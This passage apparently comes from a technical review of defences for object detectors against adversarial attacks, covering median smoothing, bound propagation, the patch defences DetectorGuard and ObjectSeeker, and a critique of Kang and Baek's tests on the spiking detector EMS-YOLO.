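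Stronger noise brings the percentiles closer together. With $\sigma$ = 0.5 and the same budget, they are roughly the 24th and 76th. But the detector then sees much noisier images, so its predicted coordinates spread out and it misses more objects. The 2022 overview cites several studies that found this kind of trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### Turning a list of boxes into a vector

The lemma applies to one number at a time, whereas a detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order can differ from one noisy copy to the next. Chiang and colleagues treat the whole detector, including non-maximum suppression, as a black box and reorganise its output:

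1. They add noise to 2,000 copies of the image, and a separate network removes most of it again.
2. The detector runs on every copy.
3. The software puts the boxes into bins according to their class and which cell of a three-by-three grid contains their centre.
4. It sorts the boxes in each bin by position.
5. It fills empty slots with ∞, so that every copy gives a vector of the same length.
6. For each slot, it calculates the median and the outer percentiles of the four coordinates and of the label, which it treats as a fifth coordinate.

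Sorting boxes by position is not enough, because one missed box can change every slot. Suppose three pedestrians stand at pixels 100, 200 and 300, and the detector misses the first in one noisy copy. The sorted positions become 200, 300, ∞. If each pedestrian has a separate bin, only one slot changes. However, a box near the border between two bins can switch bins from copy to copy, so each bin is missing it part of the time.

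When a box is missing from a noisy copy, its slot takes the value ∞, which counts as an extreme coordinate. If the box is missing from more than 7.5% of the noisy copies, the 92.5th percentile in its slot is ∞, and the certificate cannot rule out an attack that makes the box vanish. If it is missing from more than half, the median is ∞ and the smoothed detector does not report the object even without an attack.

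In practice the limit is stricter. Chiang and colleagues estimate the percentiles from 2,000 copies and require 99.999% confidence that each estimate is conservative. Under this requirement, a box can be missing from only about 100 copies, or 5%.

### Movement, labels and false boxes

Certifying the position of a box requires finding the lowest IoU with the annotated box that an attack could cause. Each of the four coordinates has a lower and an upper bound, which gives 16 combinations. The worst box is always one of these, so the software checks them all and certifies the box if the lowest IoU is above 0.5.

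If the annotated box is 100 pixels square and the median box fits it exactly, each edge can move inwards by up to 14 pixels, since 72 × 72 / 10,000 = 0.52. For a distant pedestrian in a box 20 pixels square, the limit is just under 3 pixels. A small object therefore needs much closer agreement between the noisy copies.

The label counts as certified only if its lower and upper bounds are equal. When the bins separate classes, a change of label moves a box from one bin to another.

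False boxes enter through precision. Chiang and colleagues define

$$\text{certified recall}=\frac{\text{certifiably correct boxes}}{\text{real objects}},\qquad \text{certified precision}=\frac{\text{certifiably correct boxes}}{\text{largest possible number of boxes}}$$

The denominator of certified precision includes every slot that an attack could fill. If a false pedestrian appears in 10% of the noisy copies, the smoothed detector does not report it, but the certificate must allow for it because an attack might raise its share above half. The certified AP, which combines certified precision and recall at five confidence thresholds, is therefore a lower bound under suppression, false boxes, wrong labels and displaced boxes. Kang and Baek's claim about suppression does not apply to this certificate, which has covered the other failures since 2020.

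### What the guarantee is worth on COCO

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 COCO images with $\sigma$ = 0.25 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.36. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Detector | Original AP | AP after smoothing | Certified AP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing reduced YOLOv3's accuracy by about a third even without an attack. The two R-CNN detectors were slightly more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing but had less than half YOLOv3's certified AP, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well a detector can be certified.

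The denoiser was essential because the detectors had not learned to handle noise. Without it, smoothed YOLOv3 had an AP of 9.49% and a certified AP of 0.44%. Without bins, and with the boxes sorted by confidence instead of position, the AP was 17.60% and the certified AP was 1.24%.

The ℓ2 budget of 0.36 is very small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, it lets an attacker change about 130 of the 270,000 values in a 300-by-300 image by 8/255 each, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows that change to every value. Turning even one black pixel white exceeds the ℓ2 budget, so certificates against patches need a different method.

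The method is also slow because it runs the detector 2,000 times per image. At 20 milliseconds per run, one image would take 40 seconds. In 2026, Lébé and colleagues still considered such methods difficult to use where detection has to be fast.

In a further test with 500 images and a confidence threshold of 0.8, the guarantee weakens as the budget grows. The last column, calculated from precision and recall, compares the largest possible number of boxes with the number reported on clean images.

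| ℓ2 budget | Percentiles used | Certified recall | Certified precision | Largest possible number of boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no attack) | 50th | 16.07% | 89.30% | 1.0 × |
| 0.10 | 34th and 66th | 13.46% | 63.13% | 1.2 × |
| 0.25 | 16th and 84th | 10.79% | 41.39% | 1.4 × |
| 0.36 | 7.5th and 92.5th | 9.10% | 28.86% | 1.8 × |
| 0.50 | 2nd and 98th | 6.78% | 15.82% | 2.4 × |

At a budget of 0.36, more than half of the correct detections are guaranteed to survive, but precision may fall to a third of its original value. The certificate therefore protects better against losing real objects than against reporting false ones. It also allows the number of boxes to rise while the number of correct ones falls, so it does not assume count–accuracy coupling.

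### The gap between the bounds

Chiang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed YOLOv3 with a version of DAG and lowered its recall by only 1.1%. They conclude that the guarantee is probably far below the detector's true robustness. They don't give the confidence threshold for this test, but at 0.8 the smoothed detector's recall on the full set of images was 20.9% and its certified recall was 11.4%. If the attack lowered recall by 1.1 percentage points at that threshold, the worst-case recall would be between 11.4% and 19.8%.

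The lower bound is probably loose, for two reasons. The certificate treats the coordinates separately, as if one perturbation could push all four edges of every box in the image to their worst positions at once. It also covers any detector that could have produced the observed percentiles, including ones far more fragile than YOLOv3.

The upper bound may be just as loose. The attack took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, while the detector used 2,000. DAG also tries to cause wrong labels, so it did not search specifically for ways to hide objects or displace boxes, and recall does not measure false boxes. The 1.1% loss therefore shows that one modest attack failed, but it does not establish that the detector is robust.

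A certified output can also be wrong, because a certificate guarantees only that the output is stable. Vo and colleagues slightly altered images so that certified classifiers gave them a wrong label with a valid certificate.

### Bound propagation

Later researchers have reused median smoothing for other tasks. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applies it to networks that rate image quality, and *COMMIT* (2024) to three-dimensional detectors that combine several sensors. *COMMIT* certifies boxes against semantic changes to a scene instead of small changes to its pixels. It splits the range of possible changes into short intervals, finds a lower bound on the IoU for each and reports the lowest.

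Bound propagation avoids random noise altogether. It calculates what a network could output for any image within the budget, layer by layer. In the simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), every value in the network has a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives the rule for a layer $k$ with weights $W^k$, leaving out constant terms:

$$l^{k}=W_+^{k}\,l^{k-1}+W_-^{k}\,u^{k-1},\qquad u^{k}=W_+^{k}\,u^{k-1}+W_-^{k}\,l^{k-1}$$

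$W_+$ contains the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones. Suppose a neuron computes $2a-b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) ignores the connections between values. If two neurons are always equal and lie between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but IBP bounds it between −0.2 and 0.2. These errors accumulate over many layers until the bounds are useless. Methods such as CROWN reduce the problem by expressing each bound as a linear function of the input, so that shared terms can cancel. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN adds a search. If a bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the set of inputs into smaller parts and tries again on each. The bounds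 tighten as the parts shrink, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to a detector that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. An existing verifier calculates how far each edge of the predicted box could move. A second step converts these ranges into the lowest possible IoU with the true runway.

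The second step can change the IoU bound considerably. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and each edge of the predicted box can move by 7 pixels in either direction. The area of the predicted box is then between 7,396 and 12,996 square pixels, and its overlap with the true box is between 7,396 and 10,000. Ordinary interval arithmetic combines the smallest overlap with the largest area, which gives an IoU of 7,396 / 15,600 = 0.47. No single box has both, since the smallest overlap belongs to the smallest box. The true minimum is 7,396 / 10,000 = 0.74.

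Cohen and colleagues proved that the minimum always occurs when every coordinate is at one of its limits, so checking the 16 combinations gives the exact value. Chiang and colleagues had used the same calculation four years earlier. The table gives the share of runway boxes whose IoU provably stays at 0.5 or more when any pixel can change by up to the budget. Both columns use CROWN for the first step.

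| ℓ∞ budget, out of 255 | Interval arithmetic for IoU | Exact minimum IoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.15 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.0% | 27.8% |

The budget column is correct only if the original experiment used colour values from 0 to 1. All three budgets are smaller than one step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. With plain IBP as the first stage, the method could not verify any boxes.

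The results were better for uniform brightness changes, which add the same amount to every pixel. At a change of about two steps out of 255, the method verified 66.7% of the runway boxes. Its guarantees were weaker when the aircraft was far away and the runway small, in one case only an IoU of 0.34. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to instability in the detector, although a loose bound from the first step could have contributed.

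Their networks always output exactly one box, without a class label or non-maximum suppression. An attack therefore cannot suppress the box, and the certificate covers only its displacement. The researchers left YOLO detectors and non-maximum suppression to future work.

Others have verified a much smaller version of YOLOv2 against the opposite failure, in which an attack suppresses the detection of an object. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 72 tasks in which the verifier must prove that at least one box still detects the same object with sufficient confidence, whatever the attacker does within the budget. The condition allows additional false boxes, and it applies to the network's raw output, before non-maximum suppression.

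This network is hard to verify even though its input is only 52 by 52 pixels, about a thirty-third as many pixels as a 300-by-300 image. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) reports that α,β-CROWN verified 48 of 116 tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark and timed out on the rest after five minutes each.

The reliability of a formal proof also depends on the program that produces it. In the main part of the 2026 competition, which covered many kinds of network, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result.

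Certification is much more advanced for classifiers, partly because researchers train them to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues list a classifier of 32-by-32 photographs with 57.2% accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8. Cohen and colleagues suggest training detectors similarly, by including the worst-case IoU in the loss, but they have not yet tried it.

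## Certificates against patches that hide objects

Median smoothing limits the damage from small changes to the whole image. A certificate against patches instead assumes that all the changes lie in one small region. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) presented what they describe as the first such certificate for object detectors.

The guarantee applies to one object at a time. Suppose the attacker can put one 32-by-32-pixel patch anywhere in the image and fill it with any pattern. If a pedestrian is certified, the system will either report a box that covers at least part of the pedestrian or raise an alarm, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. Certified recall is the share of annotated objects that have this guarantee.

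### DetectorGuard: an alarm for unexplained objects

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector next to a second network that is less accurate but harder to manipulate:

1. The ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, outputs its boxes.
2. The second network classifies a small window at every position in the image as one of the object classes or as background.
3. The software ignores which class the network chose and marks every position where the evidence for some object exceeds a threshold.
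4. It deletes all marks that lie inside one of the detector's boxes, since the box explains them.
5. If a dense cluster of marks remains, the system raises an alarm. Otherwise it outputs the detector's boxes unchanged.

The second network resists patches because each of its features depends on only a small part of the image, its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a common classifier, the receptive field measures 483 by 483 pixels. That is larger than the whole 416-by-416 test image, so one patch can affect every feature. The network in DetectorGuard has receptive fields of 33 by 33 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart. If $p$ is the width of the patch, $r$ the width of the receptive field and $s$ the spacing, the patch can reach at most

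$$n=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

features in each direction. For a 32-pixel patch, $n$ is 64/8 = 8, so the attacker controls at most 64 of the 2,304 features.

A few features could still outweigh all the others if their values were extreme. Suppose ten features each add 10 points of evidence for "person", and the attacker changes one of them to −1,000. The total drops from 100 to −910. DetectorGuard therefore replaces negative values with zero, so the total cannot drop below 90.

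This gives a simple way to certify an object that the detector finds in the clean image. For every possible patch position, the certification program sets all features within the patch's reach to zero and checks whether a cluster of marks remains inside the object's box. If a cluster remains for every position, no patch can erase it. The attacker can still fool the ordinary detector completely, but the unexplained cluster then triggers the alarm. The attacker can prevent the alarm only by making the detector put a box over the marks, and that box covers part of the object.

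### Why clean accuracy barely falls

Patch-robust classifiers make many mistakes. According to Xiang and Mittal, the best one at the time lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. Most of these mistakes do no harm in DetectorGuard. Confusing a bicycle with a motorbike has no effect because DetectorGuard ignores the class. If the classifier misses an object, it leaves no marks to check against the ordinary detector's boxes, so DetectorGuard keeps the detector's box.

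Marks are a problem only on empty background, where they can raise a false alarm. Xiang and Mittal set the thresholds high enough to make false alarms rare. With YOLOv4, AP fell from 92.9% to 92.4% on VOC and from 73.6% to 73.4% on COCO.

The second network's weakness lowers certified recall instead, because high thresholds leave many real objects without a reliable cluster. Even with a hypothetical base detector that made no errors on clean images, DetectorGuard could certify only 28.6% of VOC objects against patches far from the object and 8.3% against patches on it.

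The small drop in AP also understates the problem of false alarms. On the KITTI driving dataset, 1.7% of clean images triggered a false alarm. At 30 frames per second, that would average one every two seconds, though in video they would probably come in bursts. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could hand control to the driver after an alarm, which would be impractical at this rate.

### ObjectSeeker: detection on partly hidden images

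*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removes both the second network and the alarm. It runs an ordinary detector on copies of the image with large areas blacked out. If the blacked-out area contains the whole patch, the attacker cannot influence the detector's output for that copy.

Earlier certified masking methods, developed for classifiers, needed to know the size of the patch to choose suitable masks. ObjectSeeker avoids this by dividing the image along straight lines:

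1. It draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones.
2. For each line, it makes one copy with everything on one side blacked out and another with everything on the other side blacked out, which gives 120 copies.
3. The detector runs on the original image and on every copy.
4. The software deletes a box found in a copy if a box of the same class from the original image covers more than 60% of it.
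5. It merges the remaining boxes that largely overlap and adds them to the boxes from the original image.

When an image is clean, the detector usually finds every object in the original, so step 4 deletes nearly all the duplicates and ordinary accuracy drops by only about one point. If a patch hides a pedestrian in the original, step 4 has no matching box there, so it keeps the boxes from the copies and the pedestrian appears in the output.

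### One pedestrian, two patch positions

For example, in an image of 310 by 310 pixels, the lines are 10 pixels apart. A pedestrian occupies a box from 100 to 140 pixels across and from 100 to 200 down. The attacker's patch is 31 by 31 pixels, or 1% of the image.

Suppose the patch lies well to the right of the pedestrian, starting at pixel 220. One of the copies has everything to the right of pixel 220 blacked out, which removes the patch and leaves the pedestrian fully visible, so the detector finds the correct box. The attacker cannot change this box but can try to get it deleted in step 4. Deletion requires the detector to produce a "person" box in the original image that covers more than 60% of the correct box. This second box stays in the output, so the system still detects the pedestrian.

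Now suppose the patch is on the pedestrian's stomach, from 105 to 136 across and from 135 to 166 down. Any vertical cut that removes the patch also removes the whole pedestrian. With horizontal cuts, blacking out everything above 170 leaves the lower legs, and blacking out everything below 130 leaves the head and shoulders. The certificate depends on whether the detector can recognise a person from one of these two strips.

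Suppose it recognises the legs but draws the box 20 pixels too far down. The box measures 40 by 50 pixels, with 1,200 of its 2,000 pixels on the pedestrian and 800 below the feet. A box that deletes it must cover more than 1,200 of its pixels. At most 800 of those can be below the feet, so more than 400 must be on the pedestrian. The general condition is

$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b|}{|b|}>T$$

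Here $b$ is the object's true box, $b_m$ is the box found in the masked copy, and $|b_m\setminus b|$ is the area of $b_m$ outside the object. The deletion limit $\tau$ is 0.6, and $T$ is the share of the object that the final box must cover. In the example, the left side is (1,200 − 800) / 4,000 = 0.1. The merging in step 5 can only enlarge a box, so the guarantee still holds after merging.

The object is certified if, for every possible patch position, at least one copy without the patch yields a box that meets the condition. This calculation needs the clean image, the true box and an assumed patch size. A car has none of these for the pedestrian in front of it, so certified recall describes performance on a test set and cannot be used by the car to determine which objects are safe. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the related problem of certifying images after deployment, when they may already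 contain a patch.

### How many objects have the guarantee

Xiang and colleagues tested both defences with a square patch covering 1% of the image. A patch counts as over the object if any part of it lies inside the object's box, and as far if it is more than 10% of the image's width and height away from the object. Patches in all other positions count as near. The table gives certified recall for the detector YOLOR, with the confidence threshold set so that it finds 80% of the objects in clean VOC and KITTI images and 60% in COCO.

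| Dataset and patch position | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker, any label | ObjectSeeker, correct label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOC, far | 32.7% | 61.9% | 58.9% |
| VOC, near | 25.1% | 49.8% | 46.7% |
| VOC, over | 12.0% | 21.5% | 18.0% |
| COCO, far | 13.7% | 44.6% | 41.5% |
| COCO, near | 8.0% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| COCO, over | 3.0% | 18.1% | 15.5% |
| KITTI, far | 24.2% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| KITTI, near | 8.3% | 49.0% | 48.9% |
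| KITTI, over | 0.7% | 10.3% | 10.3% |

Across two detectors, ObjectSeeker certified about 10 to 40 percentage points more objects than DetectorGuard on VOC and COCO, and up to 58 points more on KITTI. With correct labels required, ObjectSeeker lowered YOLOR's AP on clean images from 94.3% to 92.9% on VOC, from 70.3% to 69.3% on COCO and from 93.2% to 92.9% on KITTI.

The guarantee is weakest for patches on the object, which is where someone trying to hide from a camera would hold one. This is partly because many objects are tiny. In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch, which can cover some of them entirely. Larger patches weakened the guarantee for patches on the object further, but enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image hardly affected the VOC results for patches near or far from the object.

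On KITTI, ObjectSeeker certified 82.3% of objects against far patches, although the detector finds only 80% of them in clean images. The certified figure can be higher because its standard is looser. An ordinary correct detection needs an IoU of at least 0.5, whereas the certificate uses $T$ = 0 and accepts a box that covers any part of the object, even a box around the entire image.

Stricter standards lower the figures considerably. Averaged over all values of $T$ from 0 to 1, certified recall on VOC was 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for near ones and 4.35% for patches over the object. A variant of ObjectSeeker that guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only against far patches, certified 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO. A rough box may be enough for counting people, but a robot steering between obstacles needs to know where each obstacle ends.

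A certified defence is also not always the best against known attacks. NutNet, for example, scored higher in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Another recent defence, *DisPatch* (2025), uses a diffusion model to disarm patches and reports results under particular hiding attacks.

### The price in computation

DetectorGuard adds little delay if the two networks run in parallel on separate graphics processors. An image from VOC then takes 54.2 milliseconds instead of 54.0. On a single processor, the time roughly doubles.

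With its standard 30 lines in each direction, ObjectSeeker needs 121 detector runs per image. With ten lines, it took 771 milliseconds on one graphics processor and 117 on eight. Halving the image width from 1,280 to 640 pixels cut the eight-processor time to 40 milliseconds, fast enough for 25 frames per second, and lowered certified recall from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 320 pixels, certified recall fell to 41.2%. DetectorGuard certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when the available computing power is less than about 20 times what the ordinary detector needs.

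Certified classifiers face the same choice. Methods with small receptive fields process an image once but lose accuracy, while masking methods stay accurate but often need 10 to 100 times the computation. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two by splitting the network. The first layers have small receptive fields and run only once. The defence then masks parts of their output features and runs the remaining layers on each masked version.

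Moving the split later in the network reduces the computation PatchCURE needs but usually makes it less accurate. Its fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended classifier, with certified accuracy more than 18 percentage points higher than earlier fast defences. The same idea might reduce ObjectSeeker's computation, but detectors also have to locate objects, and PatchCURE's tests cover only classifiers.

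### False boxes, wrong labels and several patches

Neither DetectorGuard's certificate nor ObjectSeeker's limits false boxes. DetectorGuard accepts any box where its second network marks nothing, because that network often misses real objects. This rule protects clean accuracy, but it also lets a false pedestrian through without an alarm. ObjectSeeker keeps every box from the original image and can add false ones from copies in which the patch is still visible.

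Xiang and Mittal propose checking each box with a robust classifier and discarding those classified as background, but they did not test this extension. They would accept a false box that fits closely around the patch, since a patch has no correct label, although a car could still brake for such a box. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) reports that patches in the background created boxes limited to about the size of the patch.

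DetectorGuard ignores labels, so a "kite" box over a pedestrian prevents an alarm. Xiang and Mittal argue that a car will stop even for a mislabelled obstacle, though they acknowledge that this argument does not hold for traffic signs. ObjectSeeker can guarantee a correctly labelled box, because in step 4 a "kite" box cannot delete a "person" box. The false "kite" box also stays in the output, so the car receives two conflicting labels for the same pedestrian.

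Both guarantees also assume a single patch. With one patch to the left of a pedestrian and another to the right, no single ObjectSeeker mask can remove both and leave the whole pedestrian visible. Xiang and colleagues therefore tried pairs of masks against two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. On 200 VOC images, certified recall was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for near ones and 5.1% for patches over the object. They checked only one in 2,500 pairs of positions, so these figures are estimates rather than proofs.

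Kang and Baek's claim that developers validated defences only under suppression fits these two certificates better than the other defences. Both define robustness as resistance to hiding attacks, and false boxes cannot lower certified recall. This choice was deliberate. Xiang and Mittal argue that a detector has to find an object before it can label it.

Neither DetectorGuard nor ObjectSeeker relies on the number of detections. Suppose an attack removes the box from a certified pedestrian and creates a false one on an empty stretch of road. The count stays the same, so a count alarm would not respond. DetectorGuard would still raise an alarm because its marks on the pedestrian have no matching box, and ObjectSeeker would restore the missing box from one of its masked copies of the image.

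## All five components tested on one spiking detector

Kang and Baek tested all five components on a single detector, EMS-YOLO. When they attacked it with PGD at a budget of 8/255, its mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042, but the number of boxes fell by only 29%. They call this combination Quality Corruption, and it is a counterexample to count–accuracy coupling. Their explanation, that it is caused by the kind of arithmetic the network uses, has much weaker support.

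### How a spiking detector computes

The neurons of an ordinary network pass on numbers of any size. A neuron in a spiking neural network either sends a pulse, called a spike, or sends nothing, at each of several time steps. Between spikes it keeps a running total of its input, the membrane potential, part of which leaks away at every step. Su, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Directly-Trained Spiking Neural Networks for Object Detection*, introduced EMS-YOLO with neurons that follow this rule:

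$$V_{t+1}=\tau V_t(1-X_t)+I_{t+1},\qquad X_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } V_t\ge V_{\mathrm{th}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$V_t$ is the membrane potential at step $t$, $I_{t+1}$ is the new input and $X_t$ is the output. The factor $1-X_t$ resets the potential to zero after a spike. Su and colleagues set the leak factor $\tau$ to 0.25 and the threshold $V_{\mathrm{th}}$ to 0.5. With a constant input of 0.6, the neuron fires at every step. With an input of 0.45, the potential is 0.45 at the first step and 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.56 at the second, so the neuron fires at every other step. With an input of 0.3, the potential never exceeds 0.4, so the neuron never fires.

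Such networks are attractive mainly because they save energy. Because a spike is always 0 or 1, the network can add up weights without multiplying them first. Su and colleagues assume that an addition uses 0.9 picojoules and that a multiplication followed by an addition uses 4.6. They estimate that EMS-YOLO needs about a sixth of the energy of an ordinary network with the same structure. Its mAP on COCO is 0.501, compared with 0.565 for the ordinary network.

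Spikes cause a difficulty for both training and attacks. The output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD would have no direction to follow. Developers therefore substitute an invented slope, the surrogate gradient. EMS-YOLO uses a rectangle of width $a$ around the threshold:

$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial V}\approx\begin{cases}1/a & \text{if } |V-V_{\mathrm{th}}|\le a/2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

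The network still sends all-or-nothing spikes, but the gradient calculation treats neurons near the threshold as if their output rose steadily. PGD on a spiking network therefore follows an approximate gradient and can miss damaging images that a better approximation would find.

### Four spiking detectors under the same attack

Kang and Baek compared four published spiking detectors with the ordinary detectors they derive from. EMS-YOLO's counterpart is YOLOv3-tiny, which has a similar detection head but a different backbone. SpikeYOLO derives from YOLOv8s, and SpikingYOLOX and its successor, Adv-SpikingYOLOX, derive from YOLOX-S.

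The four also differ in how closely they match the chips designed for spiking networks. These chips are most efficient when neurons send only 0 or 1, all arithmetic is addition, and the network avoids large matrix multiplications. In Kang and Baek's classification, which they say is not an industry standard, only EMS-YOLO meets all three conditions. SpikeYOLO's neurons send whole numbers from 0 to 4, and the other two use neurons that send −1, 0 or 1.

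Kang and Baek ran their suppression-oriented PGD for ten steps on the first 1,000 images of the COCO validation set, with the same settings for every detector. The table gives their main results as percentages of each detector's clean values.

| Detector | Norm and budget | DRR | Loss of mAP | QCI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMS-YOLO | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% | −16.3 |
| EMS-YOLO | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% | +8.8 |
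| EMS-YOLO | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% | +63.0 |
| EMS-YOLO | ℓ2, 10 | 89.6% | 87.1% | −2.5 |
| EMS-YOLO | ℓ2, 20 | 77.7% | 93.0% | +15.4 |
| EMS-YOLO | ℓ2, 30 | 62.0% | 96.4% | +34.4 |
| YOLOv3-tiny (ordinary) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 99.6% | 95.9% | −3.7 |
| SpikeYOLO | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 85.6% | 91.1% | +5.5 |
| SpikingYOLOX | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 99.2% | 96.8% | −2.4 |
| Adv-SpikingYOLOX | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 99.2% | 95.2% | −4.0 |

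The other three spiking detectors mainly lost boxes at every budget under both norms, and so did the ordinary detectors. Compressing YOLOv3-tiny by storing its weights with fewer bits or deleting some weights did not change this.

One of Kang and Baek's example photographs has five correct boxes when clean. Under attack, YOLOv3-tiny reports no boxes, while EMS-YOLO still reports five, all on parts of the image with no object. Kang and Baek write that EMS-YOLO "retains" its detections, but the attack has suppressed all five correct detections and produced five false ones. A count of missed objects would reveal this failure, but DRR does not.

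Results also varied widely around the average. Of the 980 images with at least one clean detection, accuracy fell more than the count in 88% and less in the other 12%. The per-image QCI had a median of 33 and a minimum of −254, which is possible only if the remaining boxes were at least 2.5 times as precise as the clean ones. At the other extreme, some images gained a great many boxes, so the overall DRR of 29% combines large gains with losses.

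### What happened to the five components

Kang and Baek state that the detection-rate metric (DRR) by definition misses some of the damage an attack does, and their results support this. Judged by DRR, the attack at a budget of 2 is more than twice as severe as the one at a budget of 8, although the attack at 8 reduces accuracy far more.

Kang and Baek did not run a count monitor, and whether one would detect a 29% fall depends on its settings. An upper limit on the count would also flag the images in which the number of boxes rose. The one photograph in which five different boxes replace the original five would pass both the lower and the upper limit.

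A monitor could also track the boxes' confidence, their size and the number of classes they fall into, all of which can be measured without knowing the right answer. Kang and Baek describe the corrupted output as "indistinguishable from correct operation", yet they report that its boxes have lower confidence, are smaller and fall into fewer classes than usual. They caution that the images vary too much for a fixed threshold, and similar box statistics predicted natural failures poorly in tests by Rahman and colleagues. Nobody has measured how well these signals would work here.

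A spiking detector also has membrane potentials, which a monitor can read without using the boxes. *Vmem-φ* (2026) presents a monitor that reads them in the first part of a partly spiking detector, which works on data from an event camera (a sensor that records changes in brightness). The paper fits the monitor to clean data only and tests it on sensor faults. The worst fault, a flood of false events, lowered the detector's mAP from 0.341 to 0.003. Deliberate attacks are a harder test, because the attacker can try to keep the membrane potentials normal.

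Kang and Baek tested ten input purification filters, and all of them raised DRR, from 31.5% in this run to between 58% and 75%. They conclude that the filters make the failure visible but restore nothing.

The second half of that conclusion is wrong. The attack cut mAP from 0.528 to 0.042, and the best filter, JPEG compression, raised it to 0.249. That recovers about 43% of the loss, but the detector still performs much worse than on clean images. The attack also did not account for the filter, so an adaptive attacker could probably reduce the gain.

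After filtering, the count has fallen by more than half, so a system that combines filtering with a count monitor might detect an attack that the monitor alone missed. Kang and Baek argue that Quality Corruption defeats all the defences at once, but they tested each one separately. To test the combination, they would also have to run the filters on clean images, because a filter that removes many boxes from those images would require a lower alarm limit.

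Adversarial training had the worst result. Kang and Baek trained EMS-YOLO on attacked images at five learning rates, using subsets of 2,000 images. At the highest rate, clean mAP fell almost to zero within three epochs (passes through the training images). At a rate ten times lower, they continued for 20 epochs:

| Epochs | Clean mAP | mAP under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
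| 10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Over the same period DRR rose from 24% to 82% and QCI fell from +67 to −33. The training removed the surplus false boxes mainly by making the detector output very little under attack.

After five epochs, mAP under attack had more than doubled, although Kang and Baek write that it "barely changes", and the detector had lost nearly half its clean accuracy. After that, both scores fell. Adversarial training normally raises accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy, so a decline in both suggests that the training procedure itself was damaging the detector. Two thousand images is a small training set for COCO's 80 classes; Zhang and Wang used about 16,000 for 20 classes.

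As a control, Kang and Baek gave SpikingYOLOX the same training, and it gained robustness and lost some clean accuracy, as is usual. They infer that the procedure is sound and that EMS-YOLO's arithmetic caused the collapse in its clean accuracy. A more direct control, which their main text does not describe, would be to train EMS-YOLO on the same 2,000 images without attacking them. If its clean accuracy still collapsed, adversarial images could not be the cause.

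Another way to make a spiking network robust is to train an ordinary network on attacked images, transfer its weights to a spiking network and then fine-tune the result. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* after finding direct adversarial training infeasible for spiking classifiers with most of their connections removed. EMS-YOLO has an ordinary counterpart with the same structure, so researchers could try this method for detection too.

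For empirical certification, Kang and Baek compare two attacks. Ten-step PGD left mAP at 0.042, lower than the 0.056 left by 100 steps of APGD. They therefore argue that certifying with the nominally strongest attack "bounds the wrong direction". Reporting the lowest mAP from any attack, here 0.042, avoids this problem.

The paper's better point is that an operator cannot tell from one accuracy figure whether a failure will be noticed. The two attacks reduce accuracy by about the same amount, but one removes 29% of the boxes and the other 89%. An evaluator would have to report missed objects and false boxes separately to show this difference.

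### A larger budget that removed fewer boxes

The attack removed 75.4% of EMS-YOLO's boxes at a budget of 2 but only 29.0% at a budget of 8. An attacker with the larger budget could reuse the images found at the smaller one and still remove 75.4%, so the search at 8 missed much stronger attacks than those it found. The ℓ2 results show the same problem, with DRR falling from 89.6% to 62.0% as the budget grows. The same weakness in the search could explain both sets of results, although Kang and Baek cite the agreement between the two norms as evidence that the effect is genuine.

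The steps may have been too coarse. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each step was a quarter of the budget, so a single step at a budget of 8 changed a colour value by as much as a budget of 2 allows in total. Steps that large can skip the images that suppress the most boxes.

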